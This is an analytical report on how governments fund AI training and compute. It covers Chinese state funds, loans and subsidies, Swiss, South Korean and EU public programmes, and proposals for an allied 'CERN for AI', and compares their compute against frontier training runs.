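Donated shares risk making a later rescue more likely. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the labs want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to turn a profit. If millions of households held AI shares through a public fund, a president would find it harder to let a lab go bankrupt. Zuckerman also reports that economists warn that a government already running a deficit would have to borrow to buy shares. It would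 still owe the money if the shares became worthless.

Senator Sanders's bill bans the fund from giving money to failing AI companies. The ban doesn't cover the rest of the federal budget, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from general taxes. Congress could also repeal a wider ban, and lawmakers would be most tempted to do that in a crash, when the public fund was losing money too.

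## How China's state pays for AI

Chinese government funds buy new shares in AI labs for cash, something most American plans for public stakes do not include. The state also finances chipmakers, lends through its banks, helps pay for data centres and gives companies vouchers for computing time. But the labs get most of their money from private investors, parent companies and customers, and public money goes mainly to chips.

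Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* surveys 13 Chinese companies and expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is double the 2025 figure, but only about 17% of the $800 billion the paper estimates for the United States. Three of the 13 are state-owned telecom operators, so part of this spending is public.

Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that state funds and similar institutions supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state investors supply 47%, and banks, most of them also state-owned, supply another 14%. The state's share of direct investment in the rest of the industry, which includes the labs, must therefore be below 25%.

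### Funds that buy shares

The state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, is the largest of the investment funds. It raised about 343 billion yuan in two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, and announced a third round of 344 billion yuan in 2024. It buys stakes in chipmakers and in companies that supply their equipment and materials.

In January 2025 the third round committed 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) to a new national fund that can invest only in AI, so adding the two funds together would count that money twice. An industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the AI fund had backed a number of projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), but the ministry has never published a list of them. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) used company registers and press reports to trace about 16 investments. Their disclosed amounts totaled 5.4 billion yuan,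 or 9% of the fund, after 21 months.

The fund has a 13-year life, so a slow start isn't a failure, but its announced size is a poor guide to what companies have received. The same is true of other state funds:

| Fund | Announced size | Money in place or spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed investments |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 100 billion yuan | 30.1 billion yuan paid in by investors |
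| Shenzhen technology fund, Pingshan district | 2 billion yuan | 600 million yuan in the first stage |
| Hunan measuring-equipment fund | 1 billion yuan | 789 million yuan in the first stage |

Only the first row shows money that has reached companies. The other rows show money that investors have put into the fund, and its managers may not have spent that money yet.

姚 (2026) lists the Shenzhen and Hunan funds in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, a roundup of local funds from one week in September. Shenyang announced a billion-yuan AI fund that week, and another new Shenzhen fund planned to invest the same amount in AI and advanced manufacturing. State-owned companies are setting up funds too. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reports that the insurer China Life planned one worth $737 million.

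Some of this state money has replaced foreign capital. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, July 2026) describes the state as the country's largest technology investor. A start-up that takes money from a city fund today might have taken it from an American firm ten years ago, so the total funding available to labs has grown by less than the state's share suggests.

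### Vouchers, electricity, land and loans

Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting compute. In December 2024, Shenzhen announced a scheme specifically for training, worth up to 500 million yuan a year. It covers up to half the cost of a contract, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). That is roughly 1% of the lowest estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run, so a voucher could pay for a university's small model but would hardly matter to a leading lab. The scheme's annual budget is also a maximum, and there is no reliable national total for the vouchers companies have used.

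Electricity discounts reduce the cost of developing AI models only slightly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Energy made up only 2–6% of the development cost of the American models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so halving the price of electricity would save about 1–3% of that cost. The saving would be smaller with Chinese chips because they need more power for the same work. If a chip uses 40% more electricity at half the price, the bill falls by only 30%.

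Urban land belongs to the state, so a city can attract a data centre by granting a long lease at a low price. The income the city gives up doesn't appear in any AI budget, which makes it hard to measure.

State banks lend much larger sums. Bank of China said in January 2025 that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. That averages about $30 billion a year, but it is a target for all kinds of finance, including loans that the bank expects companies to repay. The subsidy in a loan is only the difference between the bank's terms and those a private lender would have offered. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI companies rely on shares and bank loans and, unlike American cloud companies, have yet to sell bonds on a large scale.

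### Public data centres and government customers

In 2025, Reuters reviewed government tenders and counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centre projects since 2021. Tenders show what agencies plan to buy, so actual spending may be lower. Local governments often build these centres with a telecom operator or chip supplier and then rent out the machines. AI labs can use the machines for training, but hospitals, factories and city traffic departments can use them too.

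Government agencies also buy AI services, and this helped Zhipu, a lab that trades as Z.ai, through its early years. Zhipu installed models on the computers of government bodies, state companies and banks. These installations brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an account of Epoch AI's October 2026 report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* One customer was a Hangzhou city company that wanted models for public transport, flood control and road maintenance.

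Each installation needed its own staff and upkeep, so Zhipu moved towards selling standard access online. The share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Public customers provided income while the company developed its models, but they are now a small part of its business.

### How the labs pay for training

The revenue figures below are annual rates from mid-2026. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mainly cover revenue from selling access to their models. Estimates for DeepSeek range from $500 million in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) to about $1 billion in Epoch AI's report.

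| Lab | AI revenue per year | Main private money | Known state money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | The parent's advertising and other sales | A 1% stake in a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | The parent's online shops and cloud service | None traced to training |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | Investors and a Hong Kong listing | City funds and government customers |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | Private investors | National AI fund, city funds and China Mobile |
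| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | The founder's hedge fund, then outside investors | About 980 million yuan from the national AI fund |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Investors and a Hong Kong listing | None identified |

Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. That is twice the total size of the national AI fund. But the budgets of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are under strain. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

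State money was probably most important to Zhipu. According to press accounts, the company raised about 2.8 billion yuan (nearly $400 million) in 2025 from funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. Its research compute cost $216 million in the year to mid-2025, so this money could have covered more than a year and a half of research compute at that rate. But it wouldn't have covered the company's other costs. The Politic's *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China* reports a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025 alone.

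DeepSeek, by contrast, became famous without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In May 2026 China Daily reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above 350 billion, and that the state chip fund was in talks to lead the round. The stake traced to the AI fund is only 0.28%, worth about 980 million yuan at that valuation, or 2% of the round. Other state investors may hold more.

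Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and argues that investors value it partly because they expect the state to support it. That expectation could matter more than the state's stake, since it helps the company raise private money. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion more with the backing of Tencent, a private company.

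State investors have a larger role at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The national AI fund led a funding round of more than $3.5 billion, though its own contribution isn't public. Smaller labs have found local backers. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that 01.AI received hundreds of millions of yuan from Hangzhou.

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion in all of 2025. Even if the AI fund's disclosed 5.4 billion yuan had all gone to these four companies, it would be 3% of the 179 billion. The true public share is higher, because the fund's Moonshot investment and many city investments are undisclosed, but most of the increase probably came from private investors and the stock market.

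The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives the state a larger role in a report with the House's China committee. It says leading Chinese labs are "sustaining heavy losses" with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. That is a fair description of Zhipu in 2025, but as a general account it leaves out how much ByteDance and Alibaba earn from their other businesses, and how willing private investors in both China and the United States have been to accept losses.

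Revenue from customers won't close the gap soon. Most Chinese labs release their weights, so other companies can sell the same models for less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, although it devotes more than 70% of its compute to training.

### Whether China has a central AGI project

China's national plans put more weight on using AI in the economy than on developing AGI. A 2025 State Council plan, for example, set a target for AI agents and similar products to be in use across 90% of key areas by 2030. Some Americans cite a Chinese race to AGI as a reason for a US project, and official Chinese documents give the idea some support. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote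 it a month later, and the city has had a state-backed institute for it since 2020. But the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot.

Procurement records offer firmer evidence of military demand. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告：中國自製晶片難滿足軍方需求 仍求輝達AI晶片* (吳, 2026) summarises the US-China Commission's 2026 report, which found that Chinese military units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. The Commission connects these purchases to a plan to put AI into weapons, command systems and logistics. None of these uses requires the military to train its own frontier model, and separate units buying chips for separate jobs does not look like a central project.

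The same account cites a Reuters investigation that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. At $30,000–50,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy 60,000–100,000 of them. One organisation running all of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation could perform about 4–7 × 10²⁶ operations, so a secret run about the size of Grok 4's is possible.

A secret programme that kept up with the frontier would be much harder to hide. Matching the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $51–85 billion at the same prices, or 37–61% of what Rhodium Group expects the 13 companies to spend in 2026. The programme would also need researchers, and the best-known ones work for labs that compete with each other and publish many of their methods.

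DeepSeek would be an obvious choice to lead such a project. Yet its founder said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models", according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). A government that wanted AGI first and at any price would presumably have solved that problem. Releasing weights doesn't fit a secret race either, because it gives foreign rivals the results. But this openness may not last, as the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

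Analysts mostly describe a broad industrial policy. Chan told Congress that China was working on every layer of AI from chips to applications. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", meaning roughly that the state builds the foundations and lets many companies compete under its supervision. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese start-ups, says in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* (Leong, 2026) that the government isn't trying to create one giant AI company. She says cities act more like service providers for start-ups and let the market pick the winners.

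The Chinese state can influence a lab without funding it, and this is the stronger argument for concern. In 2021 a company linked to the China Internet Investment Fund paid about 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Beijing can also use licences, security laws and Party committees inside companies. If it decided to combine the labs, it could probably do so much faster than Washington could. The funding records are good evidence of what the state has done so far, but they would be of little use for predicting such a decision.

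### The effort to build chipmaking machines

China appears to have something like a Manhattan Project to develop the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short wavelengths of light to print patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from shipping any to China.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Recruits could receive signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan. The machine filled most of a factory floor and produced the right kind of light, but it hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the work thought 2030 was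 more realistic. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state research institutes, and people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

China's effort to build an EUV lithography machine closely resembles the Manhattan Project. The state set the goal, pays for much of the work and keeps it secret, and success can be judged by whether the machine makes usable chips. The spending also has high additionality, because no foreign company can sell China the machine and no Chinese company could expect a quick return from developing one. Frontier training in China has none of these features, since several private labs are already doing it for commercial reasons. The cost of the EUV effort is unknown, so its size can't be compared with the Manhattan Project's.

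### What export controls do to the money

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. Since then, ample money from a Chinese fund has not guaranteed that a lab can get the chips it wants.

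Tencent's investment fell in 2025 partly because it couldn't get enough AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Supply then improved as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC provided more chips and Nvidia began shipping its H200 in August 2026. But in November Nvidia stopped sending the permitted chips, and Washington issued rules against Chinese companies remotely using restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia. The US-China Commission calls the resulting gap in computing power considerable and attributes it mainly to export controls.

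China's rules make public money less useful for training. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding, and had told projects less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. The ban guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers, but a lab using a state-funded centre may have to adapt its software to weaker chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study of six companies, finds that the labs are exploring Chinese chips but still rely on Nvidia.

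If chips cost Chinese buyers 50% more for the same computing power, China's $139 billion would buy as much as $93 billion in the United States, and its spending would be worth 12% of America's instead of 17%. If the supply of chips is fixed, more public money might only raise their price. The state's preference for funding chip factories is therefore sensible, although factories take years to help a lab.

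Rhodium Group argues that a lack of finance, as well as chips, limits Chinese AI labs, and it expects any further increase in state investment to stay focused on chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To match that, the two Chinese labs would have needed both far more money and access to enough compute to spend it on.

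### Duplicated projects and idle data centres

Local competition wastes some of the money. Officials gain from new investment in their own city, so many cities have backed similar funds and data centres. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked publicly whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Reuters reported that month that China's newer data centres were using only an estimated 20–30% of their capacity. At those rates, each unit of computing used costs about three to five times as much as it would in a full data centre. Chinese media had earlier reported that as much as 80% of new computing capacity was idle. These figures are estimates from people in the industry, and no public audit covers the whole country. Reuters also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

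China can have idle data centres and still be short of compute, because a large training run needs thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them. Many local centres have a mixture of older or weaker chips, and some are in western provinces, where power is cheap but customers are far away. Officials plan to link public data centres by 2028 so that the centres can sell spare capacity through a common network. This would probably help companies running finished models more than labs training large ones.

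The problem persisted into November 2026, when an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*.

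## Public funding in Switzerland, South Korea and the European Union

Most governments can't match American or Chinese spending on AI, but some pay for training or for the computers it needs. Switzerland trained a model on a state-owned supercomputer, South Korea pays for chips for a few competing companies, and the European Union plans to share the cost of up to seven large computing sites. All three programmes try to build capacity at home, unlike the Gulf funds, which mostly buy stakes in American labs.

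### Apertus: a training run by public institutions

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project was a small state effort in which public institutions employed most of the researchers, owned the supercomputer and chose the data. In September 2025 they released the weights and the training code for anyone to use.

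Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the data was not in English. A common rule of thumb puts the size of a training run at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

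The team's own figure is slightly higher, at 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, because the rule leaves out some of the computation. That is about a third of GPT-4's total and a seventy-fifth of Grok 4's.

The Apertus run took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, renting the same computing time would have cost $9–18 million. The Swiss AI Initiative, the wider research programme behind Apertus, also started with about CHF 20 million in grants. The team used at most 4,096 chips at once, so Switzerland could have done a larger run. Using all of Alps for 100 days at 40% utilisation would provide about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, but other scientists couldn't use the machine during that time.

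On tests of language understanding and common sense, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of the same size from July 2024, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged 69.8%. The public team therefore roughly matched a model that Meta had released for free a year earlier, using a similar amount of computing. Apertus was much further behind the best commercial models of 2025 in mathematics and programming, partly because the team hadn't yet trained it on scored attempts at such problems.

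The team accepted some of this gap in return for a cleaner legal position. It used only public data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when older copies were available. It also changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word. A hospital or ministry can check what data Apertus was trained on, which it can't do with Llama or Qwen.

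Swisscom, a telecom company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered Apertus to business customers from the start. The researchers planned specialised versions for fields such as law, health and climate. These are sensible uses for a model of this size, but none needs a frontier model.

### South Korea's contest

In June 2025, South Korea began a contest to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The original target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. Each leads a group of companies and universities. The teams keep their models, so this is a subsidy rather than a state project, although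 officials decide which teams continue to receive it.

Most of the support is computing time. The ministry also set aside about 10 billion won ($7 million) for data that all teams could share, gave each team a smaller sum to prepare its own data, and offered to help pay researchers recruited from abroad.

The ministry assesses the teams about every six months and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it removed NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model used an Alibaba component to process images, which broke the rule that teams must train their models from scratch. The ministry then opened a new place, which went to the startup Motif Technologies.

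Motif lasted one round. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests:

| Team | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Continues |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Continues |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Continues |

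The scoring system explains how the team with the best index score could come last. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted it proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth

0.16 × 25 = 4 points.

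First and last place were 2.4 points apart in the experts' assessment and 5 points apart in the users', so Motif could easily lose its lead there. Officials said Motif's model was technically world-class but less usable than the others. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but the same three teams were still in the contest in October.

That choice makes sense if the government mainly wants a model that Korean companies will use, but less sense for a programme whose target was a percentage of the world's best performance. The remaining teams scored between 66% and 79% of Motif's result, and Motif was behind the world's leading models.

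The three remaining teams share support worth about 120 billion won ($89 million) for the second half of 2026, which is the cost of renting about 1,000 chips, apparently for each team, for six months. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획* (안, 2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. If a team ran all its chips for the full six months at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is one and a half times GPT-4's training compute and 6% of Grok 4's, but the team would have no computing time left for experiments. OpenAI planned to spend $89 million on compute roughly every 16 hours in 2026. The companies can add their own money, but the public support alone won't fund a frontier training run.

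### A second Korean programme

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the South Korean government will choose two finalists in its sovereign model contest in February 2027 and start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the country needed frontier AI to respond to cybersecurity threats and to solve problems that older models couldn't. Officials have changed the aim of the existing contest to catching up with the open-weight models used worldwide.

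If South Korea spent its whole new budget of $3.5 billion on compute, and split it between experiments and final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024 or as MiniMax did, it would have a total of $340–800 million for final runs. The cost of the most expensive run known by mid-2026 was in the same range. Korea could therefore probably afford one run of that size, but it would need a similar sum again for the next generation of models, when prices will be higher.

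Ownership of the results is still undecided. Nam reports that the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special company for the work. If the government funded and directed such a company, the Korean effort would change from a subsidy into a state project.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes are worth keeping, because companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against buying the same data twice. He also wants the government to define its goal first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi's point about the goal is the more serious one, because the first contest also began as an attempt to reach the frontier, and a larger budget doesn't stop that target from moving every few months.

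### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union wants to pay for computing infrastructure and let others decide what to train on it. It already funds 19 "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers, and the planned "gigafactories" would be several times larger. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* provides the legal basis. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and 38 participating states, runs the programme.

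Under the regulation, the EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment. The host country, or a group of countries, must at least match the EU's contribution. A consortium of companies and investors pays the rest, along with all the running costs. In EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, the programme's managers set out two sizes of site:

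| | Medium site | Large site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | about €400 million | about €800 million |
| Matching national money, both phases | about €500 million | about €1 billion |

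Public funding comes to €1 billion for each medium site and €2 billion for each large one, or €10 billion for all seven. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU expects another €20 billion from private investors.

Only a small part of the public money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which member states should match. The other €8 billion or so depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments haven't agreed on yet.

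The sites may also cost less than these sums imply. Two contributions of 17% would total €2 billion only if the computing equipment cost about €5.9 billion. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission estimates that an entire site will cost at least €4–5 billion. Unless bidders build well beyond the minimum, the public contribution will probably stay below the €2 billion ceiling.

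### Buying time instead of giving grants

Under the regulation, the EU can either pay for part of the equipment up front and own that part for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The call for tenders uses the second method, with quarterly payments for services that the site has already delivered. Taxpayers should therefore lose little or nothing if a consortium never finishes its site. The consortium has to borrow more at the start, but having a guaranteed customer should make borrowing easier.

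A tax credit for a data centre that the owner would have built anyway is wasted money. Even in that case, the EU and its members would get about a third of the computing time for their money, so they would waste money only if they overpaid or had no use for the time. Public researchers, small companies and others can use the EU's share for free for certain kinds of work. The EU may also hold a competition to choose European projects that train open frontier models and give them free time.

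EU state aid law generally bars governments from giving chosen companies an advantage that distorts competition, unless the Commission approves it. Support counts as state aid only if the national government is responsible for the decision to grant it, which the law calls being "imputable" to the state. Member states will therefore have no role in evaluating or choosing the bids, according to EuroHPC JU's published answers to questions. They may not discuss future bids with particular consortia, and even a promise to fund only sites within one country could give a government too much control over the choice.

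A national government must commit money to a gigafactory before it knows who will receive it. If a winning bid is on its territory, it must pay up to 17% of the equipment cost. European ministers can't review a company's plans and demand changes, as American officials could when negotiating chip factory grants. This protects competition but makes it hard to fit a gigafactory into a national plan. A government would normally need the Commission's approval to add a large subsidy of its own.

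### Where the European plan stands

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published on 30 July, set a bid deadline of 12 November, which has since been extended. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December. Bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027 because some countries needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

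Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the countries backing large sites. France has promised to order €100 million of computing time from a site in France, the same amount the EU would contribute to the first phase of a medium site. In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

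Some bidders will have to grow quickly. According to the June slides, bidders should have experience building and running an AI site of at least five megawatts, but a large gigafactory would need roughly 70–140 megawatts, depending on chip efficiency.

At their minimum full size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Amazon's New Carlisle site already has. One large gigafactory could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, slightly more than Grok 4's training run needed. But the sites are due to open 18 months after selection, probably in late 2028, with 40,000 chips or fewer in use. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a 100-day run at one of the new sites would then be less than 1% as large as the largest run.

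A public project would also have to share the machine. The EU's 17% share over five years equals about 310 days' use of the whole site, so in principle it could spend about a third of its entitlement on one 100-day run. Paying customers would lose access for those 100 days, which the site's funders are unlikely to welcome.

The plan also aims for independence from American companies, but its rules only partly support this. An EU-controlled organisation must coordinate each consortium, and the data must stay in the EU. But the June slides also allow international cloud companies to sign up as "anchor customers" and keep control of the capacity they rent. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, warned that public money could end up with foreign cloud firms. The chips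 will also be mostly American, and operators must follow any US restrictions on their use. Europe would gain control of the buildings and some of the computing time, but the United States could still block future chip orders.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

Countries that can't afford to train frontier models alone might be able to do it by pooling their money. Proposals for this often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. AI equipment is also very expensive, but frontier AI spending is on a much larger scale. CERN's whole annual budget is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in two weeks of 2026.

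The comparison with CERN also fails on security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024, posted publicly in 2025) points out that CERN could include rival states because its physics had little military use. Frontier AI has many military uses, so Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies, without China.

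The case for sharing costs rests on a forecast that each generation of models will cost about ten times as much as the one before. The labels below refer to these generations, not to the products OpenAI later released under similar names.

| Generation | Cost of the training run | Cost of the computing cluster | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 |
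| "GPT-5" | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 |
| "GPT-6" | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million |
| "GPT-7" | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million |
| "GPT-8" | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion | 100 million |

The forecast for clusters has held up well. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has 700,000 H100-equivalents, which puts it close to the third row. Belfield expected the matching training run around 2028, so the cluster may be slightly early. Belfield also thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company" and that states might have to step in, but by 2026 private companies were spending that much every year without state help.

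Belfield thinks the closest model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies pay different amounts in return for work and early access. Belfield puts the initial research and development at $400 billion, but that is closer to the cost of developing the jet and buying the whole American fleet. The allies contributed only a little over $4 billion to its development. The F-35 is therefore good evidence that allies will join an American project, but less so that they will pay for much of it.

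The partnership would start with a pilot in which its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster and decide every year or two whether to continue. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, which would draw the remaining private and national projects into it. The US government would make most decisions after consulting the other members. Allies could use the models through an online service, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights.

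Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and one run by a single country on seven measures:

| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public legitimacy | Allied project | One country | Private companies |
| Safety testing before release | Allied project | One country | Private companies |
| Protection against theft | One country | Allied project | Private companies |
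| Avoiding a race with rivals | Allied project | Private companies | One country |
| Low risk of war | Allied project | Private companies | One country |
| Low risk of misuse by its owners | Allied project | Private companies | One country |
| Chance of happening at all | Private companies | One country | Allied project |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven measures, but the ranks are Belfield's judgements, and some of the measures overlap. A project that avoids racing its rivals will usually look peaceful too, so the same advantage is counted twice. The table also gives feasibility the same weight as the other measures, although the project would bring none of its other benefits if the partners never agreed to it.

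US allies can bargain with more than money, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control key steps in chip production. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to build a joint project without the United States, but admits that the threat is weak because Asian allies depend on American forces for their defence.

The current AI budgets of the EU and South Korea would add little to an American project. The EU's €10 billion and Korea's $3.5 billion come to about $15 billion, less than four months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The allies Belfield lists could afford far more. Their combined GDP is roughly as large as America's, so if they spent 0.8% of it, the share the United States spent in the Apollo years, they would about double the budget of an American project funded at the same rate. None of them has proposed anything close to that.

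### What a country gains without reaching the frontier

The table compares the public programmes with Grok 4's training run, the largest known. The Korean frontier programme has no published run size, so its row gives a cost instead.

| Programme | Public money | What it could train | Compared with the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | $9–18 million of computing time | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (completed) | about 1% of Grok 4's run |
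| Korean contest, each team | $30 million for six months | up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 6% of Grok 4's run |
| Korean frontier programme | $3.5 billion | final runs costing $340–800 million in total | similar cost to the largest known run |
| One large EU gigafactory, at full size | up to €2 billion | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 140% of Grok 4's run, but not before about 2029 |

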